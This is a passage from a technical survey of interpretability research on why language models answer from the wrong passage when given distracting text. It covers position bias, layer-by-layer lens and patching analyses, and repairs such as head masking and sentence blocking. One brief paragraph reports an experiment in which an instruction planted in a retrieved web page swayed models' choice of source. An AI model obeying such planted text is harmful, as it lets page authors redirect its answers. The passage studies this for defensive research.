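In the first row, a loss at the first position offsets much of the gain in the middle, and average accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. In the other rows, calibration raises accuracy at every position rather than just evening it out. The method is slow because the model needs an additional run for each position in the prompt.

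Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, looked for the source of the bias earlier in the model. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key, so the prompt contained the right answer and many wrong ones. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the tokens of the right pair from attending to anything before that pair. Attention to the pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, where the model retrieves the value, and accuracy improved wherever the pair was in the list. The mask and position encoding were unchanged in those later layers, so the residual stream must have carried the difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that it carries positional information created by masking in the early layers. But the change also kept the earlier pairs from influencing the right one, and less interference from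 them could explain part of the improvement.

Yu and colleagues ran a more specific test by changing a single *channel*, one of the several thousand numbers that make up the residual stream at each token. They averaged each channel over 2,000 random strings and looked for channels that rose or fell steadily with position. From these they chose the one whose adjustment most improved performance on a set of practice prompts, then multiplied it by a factor below 1 when computing attention from the final position in the middle layers. In Vicuna-7B, a factor above 1 moved attention toward the start of the list, and a negative factor moved it toward the end. This graded response is good evidence that the channel influences position bias.

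Yu and colleagues report average gains of up to 9.3 points on questions with 20 passages and up to 15.2 points on a list of 140 key-value pairs. Gemma-7B's accuracy for a pair in the middle of the list rose from 62.4 to 97.6 percent. Llama-2-7B gained 16.6 points at the end of the list but lost 14.0 at the start, and Llama-2-13B's overall accuracy fell from 71.0 to 53.9 percent. Scores on general exam questions hardly changed in the three models they checked. The researchers note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already retrieve the values almost perfectly, which leaves the method little to improve.

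*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) reports that reordering the documents in a prompt mainly changes the output at a few decisive points. In one example, retrieval failed because the model wrote the token "M" where the right answer had "W". When the researchers corrected that token by hand, the model completed the answer correctly. In the Halden prompt, the decisive point would be the choice between "Peter" and "Ruth".

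### Fewer wrong-passage answers or more even accuracy

Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues counted how many wrong-passage answers their changes removed. The gains on SynthWiki and on the lists of pairs probably include some corrected wrong-passage answers, since the prompt is the only source of the right answer, but they may also include corrections of other errors.

Removing the bias can also make a model answer from the wrong passage. The table uses invented attention scores, each the sum of a score for how well the passage matches the question and a score for its position. In this example, the last position adds 2 and the middle position adds nothing.

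| Case | Peter's passage | Ruth's passage | Higher score | Higher score without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth last, Peter matches better | 5 + 0 | 4 + 2 | Ruth | Peter |
| Peter last, Ruth matches better | 5 + 2 | 6 + 0 | Peter | Ruth |
| Ruth last, Ruth matches better | 5 + 0 | 6 + 2 | Ruth | Ruth |

Calibration corrects the first case, causes an error in the second and leaves the third unchanged. It can help only as far as the model's estimate of relevance is accurate, and a rival passage worded almost like the question is likely to distort that estimate.

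Misleading passages do more harm in positions the model favours. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) told Qwen2.5-7B to decline to answer when no passage contained the answer, then varied the position of one highly distracting passage among four weakly distracting ones. The probability that the model answered anyway was 36 to 44 percent with the highly distracting passage at the start or end, and 28 to 34 percent with it in between. Hong and colleagues found a similar effect on medical questions. All nine models they tested were least accurate with a distracting sentence at the end, scoring 4.1 to 10.5 points lower than with it at the start or in the middle.

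However, the presence of a strong distractor mattered more than its position. With the right passage first, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.8 percent of questions correctly when the other four passages were only weak distractors. Accuracy fell to 75.1 percent with a strong distractor third and to 72.9 percent with it fifth. Most of the loss would therefore remain if the strong distractor gained no advantage from its position.

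Cuconasu and colleagues also tried to exploit the bias by taking passages from real search systems and putting those most likely to be relevant in the positions the model uses best. With five passages from their strongest system, Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.0 percent for a random order. Other models and orders showed no significant gain either. The researchers suggest that search systems rank relevant and highly distracting passages close together, so both end up in those positions. For more than 60 percent of questions, the top ten results from the better search systems included at least one highly distracting passage.

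## Layer-by-layer tracing: where the wrong entity gains the lead

Whatever favours "Ruth", whether her passage's position, its wording or a faulty pointer, must raise the score of her name at some layer. Researchers look for that layer by reading a provisional answer from every layer, or by replacing the state at one layer and checking whether the final answer changes. The two methods can point to different layers, because an error may enter the final position well before it affects the score of any name.

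### Reading a provisional answer from each layer

A model normally converts the residual stream into logits only after its last layer. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion earlier. For the state x(ℓ) after layer ℓ,

logits(ℓ) = U · norm(x(ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and U is the fixed matrix with one direction for each token. The result estimates what the model would answer if it skipped all the remaining layers.

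Suppose a model with 32 layers wrongly answers "Ruth" to the question about Halden Robotics. With invented numbers, the lens might give these logits at the final position:

| After layer | "Peter" | "Ruth" | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| 18 | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.3 |
| 22 | 8.6 | 8.1 | +0.5 |
| 26 | 11.7 | 13.0 | −1.3 |
| 32 | 14.2 | 15.0 | −0.8 |

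The two curves cross between layers 22 and 26. It is tempting to conclude that something goes wrong there.

Real curves often have this shape, with little difference for most of the network and a late split. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) traces the probability of a forbidden word through 28 layers. It stays near zero up to layer 21, whether or not the model goes on to avoid the word. Between layers 22 and 27, it keeps rising when the model fails, but peaks and falls when the model succeeds. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), a 32-layer model answers a numerical question correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. At layer 25, the probability of the right answer's first token jumps to 22.2 percent in the good format and stays at 0.3 percent in the bad one. The researchers then ask whether layer 25 causes the failure or is only where it first becomes visible, which the lens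 can't show.

### What the lens can miss

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that leads at layer 10 may lose its lead later, and that information the model needs may never appear as a leading token. In the stories about characters and drinks, for example, the final position held only a pointer to the first or second drink for many layers before it held the drink's name. If that pointer were wrong, the model would already have made an error, but the lens would probably show no lead for the wrong drink.

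*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that, on counting tasks, probes could recover the right count almost perfectly from a Qwen3 model's states at the counted items, even though the model gave the wrong number. A model may therefore still encode "Peter" when the logit for that name is low in the middle layers.

The logit lens also tends to understate what early layers contain, because they may represent information differently from the last layer. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a matrix and offset for each layer, which researchers train to reproduce the model's final output (*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, 2025). *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 12-layer model. At the eighth layer, the logit lens ranked the right next token first 17.0 percent of the time and the tuned lens 24.6 percent, but they agreed at the last layer.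 The choice of lens could therefore change the layer at which a crossing appears. The tuned lens isn't always preferable, because it learns to predict the final answer and may detect signs of that answer before the model has used them. When *LLM Microscope* (2025) used both lenses to predict whether answers were correct, neither was consistently better.

A falling curve for the gold entity can mislead as well. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) proposes that promoting a rival lowers the right answer's logit even if nothing acts against it, because the stream grows longer and normalisation then shrinks everything in it. If the added vector is at right angles to the existing stream and to the right answer's direction,

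new logit = old logit / √(1 + r²)

where r is the length of the added vector divided by that of the stream. For r = 0.5, a logit of 14.2 for "Peter" would drop to 12.7. As in ablation experiments, the rescaling applies to "Ruth" too, so the margin is a safer guide than the curve for "Peter" alone.

Averaging over prompts also hides crossings. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tend to guess at random among candidates when a prompt contains distracting premises. If the model ended up clearly favoring "Peter" on half of such prompts and "Ruth" on the other half, the average curves for the two names would coincide at every layer.

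### Patching one layer at a time

Suppose the model answers the Halden question correctly when the experimenter rewords it. The experimenter can then patch the final position's state from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. Patching after layer 14 might leave the margin at −0.8, while patching after layer 18 might raise it to +2.4.

In that case, the faulty information reached the final position between layers 14 and 18, where the lens showed almost no difference between the names. Patching the final position any earlier fails because it collects the same information again from the question's tokens. Copying heads then act on this information between layers 22 and 26, and the curves cross only there. The fault may have arisen before it reached the final position, in the states at the words "Halden Robotics".

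A repair by patching at a late layer is much weaker evidence, because after layer 26 the saved state already contains "Peter" and copying it supplies the answer. Kukreja and colleagues recovered 97.6 percent of the accuracy lost to distracting text by restoring the whole final-position state from a clean run, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

A scan doesn't always find a decisive layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), copying single-layer states from a correct run into an incorrect one didn't restore the right token at any depth. The processing may be spread over many layers, or single-layer patches may not reveal where it happens.

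### Moving a request between prompts

The saved state is easier to interpret if it comes from a prompt with different answers. Variengien and Winsor used pairs of prompts with different answers in *request patching*, which transfers one prompt's request to another without transferring its answer. In the Halden case, a second prompt could give the same three companies different founders, with Jane Moss as the founder of Halden Foods, and ask about Halden Foods. The experimenter copies its final-position state into the original prompt, which asks about Halden Robotics. The answer then depends on what the state held. The last column gives the layers at which Variengien and Winsor saw the corresponding results in Pythia-2.8b on questions about short stories.

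| What the copied state holds | Answer to the Halden question | Layers in Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet that affects the choice | Peter | before 13 |
| The request for the founder of Halden Foods | Ruth | 15 and 16 |
| The finished answer | Jane | after 27 |

In the middle row, the model applies the question from one prompt to the passages of the other. Pythia-2.8b never did this at layer 14, but at layers 15 and 16 it did so as accurately as it normally answered questions. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the request earlier, at the question's tokens, and that attention moves it to the final position around layer 15.

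The test was repeated on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks, including story questions, translation, code and arithmetic. Only the 106 pairs of model and task in which the model was right more than 70 percent of the time were kept. In 98 of these pairs, the model gave the answer to the transplanted request at least 70 percent of the probability it normally gave to right answers. On one set of story questions, the effect appeared in every model that could solve them, at roughly 40 to 80 percent of the model's depth. It also appeared when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the state must represent what the question means rather than where it appears in the prompt.

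The count of 98 uses whichever layer worked best for each pair, so it doesn't mean that one layer works for every task. Large models were an exception on strings of random letters, perhaps because the task is so easy that they can handle the request and the retrieval at the same depth. The translation task is closer to the Halden question than the story questions are, because it gives an English article about several people and asks which of them a French sentence refers to.

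*Shifting Mechanisms* applies a similar test to 22 newer models, using lists of 20 entity groups. To find the last layer before the model fetches the answer, it patches from a prompt whose answer doesn't appear in the original prompt, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with "cod". This was layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 18 in Gemma-2-2B.

The position of the global layers also seems to matter in models that combine local and global attention. Most layers of Gemma-4 2B attend only to nearby text, and every fifth layer can attend to the whole prompt. Patching first had an effect at layer 19, information about the entity in the question became important at layer 24, and the answer was complete right after layer 29. All three are global layers. In such models, a name from a distant passage could reach the final position directly only at the few global layers.

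### Overriding a distracting text

Variengien and Winsor also used request patching to correct wrong answers. Each prompt contained a story, a distracting text that named another city, and a question about the city in the story. One distracting text, an English sentence about the setting of a "next story", misled the small Pythia-410m. The other, which misled mainly Pythia-12b, was a Russian sentence that placed the story in the wrong city, repeated seven times.

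The researchers took a single prompt without a distracting text, checked its answer by hand and copied its middle-layer state into all the others.

| Model and distracting text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, English | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410m, Russian | 84% | 100% |
| Pythia-12b, English | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Pythia-12b, Russian | 15.5% | 97.5% |

The patch left the story and the distracting text in place, so the later layers could still have retrieved the wrong city. In Pythia-12b, they nearly always retrieved the right one when given a clean request. The distraction must therefore have acted largely through the final position's state in the middle layers.

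The reverse patch supports this. When the researchers moved states from prompts with the Russian text into the clean prompt, Pythia-12b's answer changed in 81.5 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for states from prompts without a distracting text. The rate was only 29 percent when the Russian text happened to name the right city, so the test was much worse at detecting a right answer that the model might have reached in the wrong way.

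All of these questions asked for a city, so the same clean request worked for every prompt. A question about a company's founder would need a clean request about that company, because copying in a request about a different one, such as Halden Foods, would create the error the patch is meant to remove.

### The heads behind the fetch

The division between request and fetch is much less clear in individual components. Variengien and Winsor used path patching on Pythia-2.8b to find which heads and MLPs directly raised the right answer's score. On average, two prompts shared only 18 percent of their main contributors, although repeated measurements on the same prompt agreed by up to 83 percent. Even among questions about the city, the overlap was only 23 percent. Some heads contributed only when the city had a particular name, such as one head for "Cusco" and another for "Valencia".

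The head that copies "Ruth" on one prompt may therefore be inactive on a similar prompt where the wrong answer is "Clara". This makes it harder to apply a fixed list of copying heads to documents with many different names.

Request patching seems to use the model's ordinary mechanisms. When the researchers moved a request for the main character's name into prompts that asked for the season, Pythia-2.8b gave the name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. The later heads behaved much as they did when the prompt itself asked for the name, though their direct effects were about 11 percent weaker.

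Changing only where the heads attended was far less effective. When every head's attention to the story was set to what it would have been if the question had asked for the name, the name's probability rose only to 0.14. The late MLPs contributed less to the name than when the prompt really asked for it, possibly because their input still encoded the request for the season. Redirecting attention to the right passage might therefore fail to correct an answer if the final position still encodes a request for the wrong thing.

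### Wrong request or wrong fetch

If the middle layers encode which fact to look up and later layers retrieve it, a wrong-passage answer can arise in two ways. The state at the final position may specify the founder of Halden Foods, and the later layers then correctly retrieve "Ruth". Or the state may specify the founder of Halden Robotics, and the later layers retrieve "Ruth" anyway. The lens could show the same late crossing in both cases.

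Patches in both directions could separate them:

| Patch at a middle layer | Result if the request was wrong | Result if the fetch was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the failed prompt into one with the same companies but other founders | That prompt's founder of Halden Foods | That prompt's founder of Halden Robotics |
| A sound request about Halden Robotics into the failed prompt | "Peter" | "Ruth" |

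A wrong fetch still has several possible causes. The model may have linked Ruth Cole to the wrong company while processing the passages, the third passage may match the request too well, or late MLPs may boost her name. A vague request might work in the new prompt but fail in the original, where the companies are harder to tell apart. A more specific request might then fix the original too.

There is some evidence for each failure. The results from the Pythia prompts with a distracting text fit a wrong request. The repeated-update experiment fits a wrong fetch, because changing the key vectors of old assignments, without changing the question, restored about half of the lost margin. No published study appears to have run both patches on wrong-passage answers that a model gave on its own.

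### Copying in the late layers of Qwen3-8B

He and colleagues asked which layers do the copying itself. They gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, prompts containing one person's name and a request for it. They made the name available only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers and replaced it with an unrelated word in all other layers.

Windows in the first half of the network never produced the name. Success peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 for the two shorter windows, and recovered toward the end. In the opposite test, the researchers blocked attention to the name in eight layers at a time. Most failures came from blocking a group just past the middle or at the end, while blocking the layers near 24 caused almost none in four of the five prompt templates. Two groups of late layers therefore seem to do most of the copying, and the layers between them less.

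This doesn't exactly match the boundary in *Shifting Mechanisms*, where Qwen3-8B had not yet fetched the answer at layer 24. An eight-layer window gives only a rough location. Copying may also start earlier when the prompt names only one person, because the model doesn't first have to determine which of several founders the question is about.

When He and colleagues let the layers outside the window attend to the name's position, success generally rose, even though that position then held an unrelated word. They conclude that early attention to a position prepares later layers to read from it.

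The words around the name have a similar effect. When they could not attend to the name, a model asked to pick out the person's name from "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute" answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". Nothing had strengthened "mouse", so weakening access to the right item was enough to make the model choose another item from the list. But "mouse" isn't a person's name, and this is a single example from an artificial intervention, so it resembles a wrong-passage answer only loosely.

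The surrounding words mostly don't store the name. When the final position could attend to them but not to the name, nearly all answers were wrong. A fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" sometimes carried enough information, while "a human" hardly helped. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in only two layers restored much of the lost accuracy, and layers 5 and 6 worked best. Successful copying near layer 20 can therefore depend on attention some 15 layers earlier.

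### How persuasive text redirects a copying head

A passage can also lead the model to fetch the answer that the passage supports. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly until the prompt argued for a wrong option. The prompt listed all four options, but the model had to identify the right one from memory. Such arguments led Llama-3-8B to answer wrongly in 46.7 percent of trials on questions it had answered correctly before.

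The researchers patched each head's output from the neutral prompt into the persuasive one. In Llama-3-8B, restoring one head in layer 17 raised the right option's probability by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next best head. Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 also had one or two such *decision heads*.

These heads copy whichever option they attend to. Restoring only the Llama head's attention, and not the content it read, still produced a gain of 42 points. The head's outputs also formed four separate clusters, one for each option. Successful persuasion moved the output to the wrong option's cluster in a single jump rather than gradually.

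The cause lay in earlier layers, where heads attended to keywords in the persuasive text, such as "Nigeria", and changed the states at the answer options. The decision head then attended more to the targeted option. Patching had the strongest effect several layers before the decision head and little effect in the layers just before it. When Sun and colleagues held the decision heads' attention fixed, the patches in earlier layers lost most of their effect on the answer.

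A lens at the final position would probably place this error at layer 17, even though the model had already altered the options several layers earlier. In the Halden prompt, the request could be correct, and the model would select the third passage because that passage's own tokens had become a better match, which would make the error a wrong fetch.

In a second experiment, models chose the best source for a query from four retrieved web pages, one of which contained an added instruction to prefer it. The instruction changed the choice in 31 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model, and restoring the same Llama head raised the original choice's probability by 32 points. The documents in this experiment do compete, but the models answered with a letter that stood for a whole page, and the added text was a command. Sun and colleagues patched only cases in which the persuasion or the instruction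 had worked, and they leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes its answer freely.

### Few curves for questions over several documents

No published study appears to plot the scores of gold and distractor entities layer by layer for wrong-passage answers to questions over several documents. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) has the closest plots, which track candidate answers suggested by the question and by an irrelevant context. In Llama-3, a general class such as "languages" scored higher in the early layers, and specific answers such as "English" and "Japanese" rose later. Candidates competed mainly in layers 17 to 24. Those from the context remained active even when the model chose one suggested by the question, so a rising score for "Ruth" does not necessarily lead to an error.

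*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the lens on prompts whose worked examples support different rules, and finds that models resolve the conflict in their final layers. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four options of a multiple-choice question at every layer. Ranking Clara, Peter and Ruth in the same way would show whether the model's eventual answer led from the start or overtook the others.

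Evidence from patching experiments on retrieved text is also limited. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) compared prompts with supportive and conflicting retrieved text. Copying the state from an early step of the answer repaired the margin much more than copying the states at the retrieved text's positions. The state at that early step may already have combined everything the model had read, so the result doesn't rule out the retrieved text as the cause of the error. When the largest gap in the margin appeared after generation had begun, it was usually within the first few words of the answer.

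*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) tests distractor documents by layer, but in a system that converts documents into small additions to the model's weights. A comparison with the document in the prompt is more informative here: accuracy was 21 percent when no later position could read the document, 44 percent when only the question's tokens could, and 43 percent when only the answer's tokens could. A curve traced only at the prompt's final position would miss what the question's tokens had already gathered and what the model reads after it starts to answer.

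## Trials of repairs: masking, scaling and blocking attention

Researchers have tried to undo the effect of distracting text by changing attention heads or internal states while the model answers. These repairs differ most in what the experimenter must know beforehand.

| Repair | What it changes | What the experimenter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Switching heads off | Everything the chosen heads write | Which heads to choose |
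| Masking context in chosen heads | What those heads read from the context | Which heads to choose, and where the context begins and ends |
| Replacing a state | The state at the final position | The state from a clean run, without the distracting text |
| Blocking a sentence | Every head's attention to that sentence | Which sentence misleads the model |
| Scaling attention | How much attention a passage receives | Usually, which passage holds the answer |

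A practical repair has to work without advance knowledge of which passage is misleading. Anyone who knew that the passage on Halden Foods was misleading could delete it from the prompt. Repairs that depend on this knowledge can still show where an error can be undone.

### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Searches for entrainment heads look for heads that promote the wrong answer. Kukreja and colleagues instead looked for heads that lose support for the right one. They gave five models questions such as "The capital of Germany is", either alone or after irrelevant text, which was a sentence of about 12 tokens or a paragraph of about 100. They scored each head by

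score(head) = average of a · max(0, D(alone) − D(with text))

Here a is the share of the head's attention from the final position that goes to the irrelevant text, and D is the head's direct logit attribution for the right answer. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Berlin" when the prompt contains only the question, and only 0.2 when the irrelevant text comes first. If 40 percent of the head's attention goes to that text, its score on that prompt is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.12. A head that adds more to the logit of "Berlin" after the irrelevant text than without it scores zero. The intrusion heads are those with the highest scores.

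In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, these heads lost support for the right answer mainly through what they read outside the irrelevant text. Little of the loss came from reading a word such as "Computers" in that text and writing against "Berlin". The researchers measured this by splitting each head's output into P, which comes from the irrelevant text, and U, which comes from all other positions, including the question. In Pythia-6.9B, the combined support of 20 such heads for the right answer fell by 0.66 logits, almost all of it in U: 0.28 came from the subject of the question, 0.23 from the words that name the relation and 0.15 from the final position. In GPT-2 XL, P accounted for 0.04 of a loss of 2.95. In four of the five models, however, P supplied most of the added support for words from the irrelevant text.

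Part of the explanation is competition for attention. When short irrelevant text came first, the heads moved 9 to 25 percentage points of their attention to it, leaving less for the rest of the prompt. The right answer can therefore lose support even if no head suppresses it. Earlier heads also attended to the irrelevant text, which may have changed the states at the remaining positions.

Intrusion heads account for only part of the harm. In Llama-3.1-8B with short irrelevant text, the researchers replaced the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads with those heads' outputs for the question alone. This reversed 24 percent of the drop in the right answer's logit, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

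### A mask on about ten heads

The researchers then masked the irrelevant text in the intrusion heads. The heads keep working, but at the final position they can no longer attend to that text. As in any attention knockout, the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. If a is the share of attention that the text used to receive, the head's new output is U/(1 − a), so the change is

o(masked) − o = −P + (a/(1 − a)) · U

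provided that the head's inputs stay the same. With a = 0.4, the factor a/(1 − a) is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The head loses everything it read from the irrelevant text, and everything else it reads grows by two thirds. The next table works this through for one head with invented contributions to two logits.

| | "Berlin" | "Computers" |
|---|---|---|
| From P | 0 | 0.90 |
| From U | 0.60 | 0.15 |
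| Total before the mask | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Change from removing P | 0 | −0.90 |
| Change from enlarging U | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Total after the mask | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In this example, "Berlin" gains only because U grows, but in GPT-2 XL both parts of the change helped. With short irrelevant text, removing P alone raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.044, enlarging U alone raised it by 0.043, and doing both raised it by 0.080.

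For the practical test, Kukreja and colleagues excluded heads that also fetch answers from useful context and kept about ten per model, roughly 1 percent of all heads. They chose the heads once, using factual questions, and applied the same mask to four other tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC are arithmetic word problems with irrelevant text added. HotpotQA requires combining two passages, and the researchers added unrelated ones. PubMedQA asks about a medical abstract placed among others. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each repair recovered, averaged over models with about 7 billion parameters.

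| Task | Mask on about ten heads | Mask on 20 heads | Clean state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The PubMedQA figure is uncertain. A second summary in the same paper, which compares all three repairs under identical conditions, lists 45.3 percent recovery for the smaller mask, which would lower the mean to about 52 percent.

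The set of 20 heads also included heads that read useful context, so its weaker result doesn't show that masking fewer heads is better in general. On the factual questions, the larger mask looked better. In Llama-3.1-8B with short irrelevant text, it raised the right answer's logit by 0.149, compared with 0.009 for the smaller mask. A gain in the right answer's logit on simple prompts was therefore a poor guide to which mask would repair more answers.

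HotpotQA comes closest to the Halden case, since the supporting passages hold the answer and the added ones may contain other names. Accuracy there depended heavily on how many passages the researchers added:

| Model | No added passages | Four added | Four, with mask | Eight added | Eight, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% | 44% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% | 42% | 24% | 58% |
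| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% | 46% | 22% | 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% | 36% | 18% | 38% |

With eight added passages, the mask raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points, but with four it changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in either direction. The formula gives no reason to expect such a jump between four and eight passages. Every accuracy score without the mask is an even number, which would fit about 50 questions per condition, so some of the variation may be chance. The scores also count only exact matches, so they don't show how many of the errors named someone from an added passage.

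Kukreja and colleagues selected the heads using text that contained no rival answer, and the right answer was in the model's memory. Support for "Berlin" was therefore in U, where the mask increases it. In the Halden prompt, a mask over all three passages would put both founders in P and remove any support these heads gave to either.

The study includes evidence on this drawback. When the prompt held only a sentence with the right answer, masking that sentence in 20 intrusion heads lowered the answer's log-probability by at most 0.024, so other heads could evidently still carry the answer. Masking heads that specialise in retrieval lowered the log-probability by 0.075 to 0.189. But when irrelevant text came before the helpful sentence, masking both in the intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The alternative is to mask only the irrelevant text, which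 requires knowing where it is.

### Replacing the final state with a clean one

The last column of the recovery table comes from a much broader repair. Kukreja and colleagues ran the prompt without the distracting text, saved the state at the final position in a late layer, and put it into the run with the distracting text. They repeated this for every token of the answer.

Restoring the clean state at a single position undoes nearly all of the damage. But the repair is made at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so late that the clean state probably supplies the answer itself. The repair also requires a run without the distracting text, and an engineer who had that run could use its answer directly.

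The 108.8 percent for GSM-IC is an average of two models. Mistral returned exactly to its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy without the distracting text, while Llama reached 67 percent, compared with a clean accuracy of 64 percent. On a version that scores only the first answer token, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 40.8 to 65.6 percent, above its clean accuracy of 57.8 percent. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that later layers combine the clean state with useful information still held at other positions. However, they chose the layer for the larger models by trying several, which favours high scores.

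An earlier intervention reduced both the harm from irrelevant text and the benefit from helpful text. The researchers took all attention heads in the middle third of the network and replaced their outputs at the final position with their outputs for the question alone. In four of the five models, this reversed 41 to 90 percent of the drop that irrelevant text had caused in the right answer's logit. When the added text stated the right answer, the same replacement removed 45 to 87 percent of the text's benefit. For the Halden question, the replacement outputs would therefore have to come from a clean run that includes the passage on Halden Robotics and leaves out the other two.

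### Ignoring a sentence or avoiding its answer

Most tests of repairs use only misleading text, so any change that makes the misleading answer less likely scores well on them. Hong and colleagues also tested what happens when the added text points to the right answer.

The researchers used 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A language model wrote sentences that evoke a particular wrong option without changing the right answer, and the researchers kept the most misleading one for each question. When one such sentence mentions that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, Llama-3.1-8B changes its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". All nine models lost 19 to 32 points. For the second half of the test, the researchers used the same procedure to produce sentences that evoke the right option.

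A repair that makes the model ignore the added sentence should restore accuracy to its clean level in both halves. A repair that makes the model avoid whichever option the sentence evokes should raise accuracy in the first half and lower it in the second. Suppose the right option normally leads a wrong one by 0.5 logits, and the sentence raises the option it evokes by 1.0. The invented figures below show the right option's lead in logits.

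| Repair | Sentence evokes the wrong option | Sentence evokes the right option |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Takes 1.0 from the evoked option | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Takes 2.5 from the evoked option | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Judged by the first half alone, the repair in the last row looks best.

Hong and colleagues trained head masks using Liu and Chu's version of the method from Niu and colleagues. The masks switched off 83 to 250 heads, depending on the model. The table gives average accuracy for four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

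| Repair | No added sentence | Sentence evokes a wrong option | Sentence evokes the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Selected heads off | 57.7% | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Random heads off | 43.4% | 26.2% | 63.8% |
| Attention to the added sentence blocked | – | 64.4% | 65.0% |

The selected mask raised accuracy by 18 points in the first half but lowered it by more than 45 in the second, to near the 25 percent expected from guessing. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy in the second half by only 15 points, so general damage can't explain the drop. Blocking attention to the added sentence in every layer and head brought accuracy close to the clean level in both halves, as expected if the model ignores the sentence.

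The mask's training examples help explain the result. They contained only sentences that evoked a wrong option, so the search could succeed by making the model less likely to choose any evoked option. The earlier head searches had the same weakness. Zheng and Shi chose the size of their mask by weighing recovery against harm on prompts without the added fact, but that check can't detect a mask that makes the model less likely to choose right answers in the context.

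Hong and colleagues did not test the intrusion-head mask, which leaves the heads running, so these results don't refute it. In a weaker check, the mask also preserved most of the benefit of a sentence that contained the right answer. But Kukreja and colleagues did not run both halves of the test on retrieved passages.

A test on the Halden passages would need two questions, one about Halden Robotics and one about Halden Foods. A repair that makes "Ruth" a less likely answer to the first should leave "Ruth" as the answer to the second. The medical questions can't replace this test, because the models answer them by choosing among four printed options using medical knowledge and the facts of the case, and the added sentence never gives the correct answer to a related question.

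### Finding the sentence to block

Blocking a sentence works only if one knows which sentence to block. EXCISE, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, looks for it in three steps:

1. Block each sentence of the case in turn and measure how far the lead of the model's top option over the second falls. The candidate is the sentence whose removal reduces the lead most.
2. Compare each sentence with the rest of the case. The model processes the two separately, and the method computes the cosine similarity of their average internal states after removing a direction that nearly all sentences share. A sentence that resembles the rest much less than the others do is *discordant*.
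3. Block the candidate if its discordance exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leave the answer alone.

The second step is necessary because the most influential sentence is often an important symptom or test result. In cases without a distractor, the most influential sentence was also the most discordant only 12 to 13 percent of the time, slightly less than chance. When a distractor had changed a right answer to a wrong one, the distractor was the most discordant sentence 78 to 93 percent of the time. The distractor is therefore usually detectable as out of place in the model's internal states, even when it changes the model's answer.

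The table shows what each part adds. Each pair of figures gives accuracy with a distractor, then without one.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meerkat-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 33.7 / 63.4 | 40.7 / 61.7 | 37.7 / 63.0 |
| EXCISE | 56.4 / 61.7 | 57.4 / 59.6 | 59.2 / 61.5 |
| Always block the most influential sentence | 47.2 / 53.2 | 48.3 / 52.2 | 49.6 / 55.1 |
| Block the most discordant sentence above the threshold | 56.0 / 61.7 | 57.8 / 60.0 | 57.6 / 61.7 |

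EXCISE raises accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points when a distractor is present and lowers it by 1.5 to 2.1 points when there is none. On a second set of medical questions without distractors, Llama's accuracy fell by 4.0 points. In the cases with a distractor, using discordance alone to choose what to block works almost as well, because each case contains only one odd sentence. When the researchers added a second irrelevant remark that was harmless, discordance alone often blocked that remark instead of the distractor, and EXCISE was 7.2 to 10.0 points more accurate.

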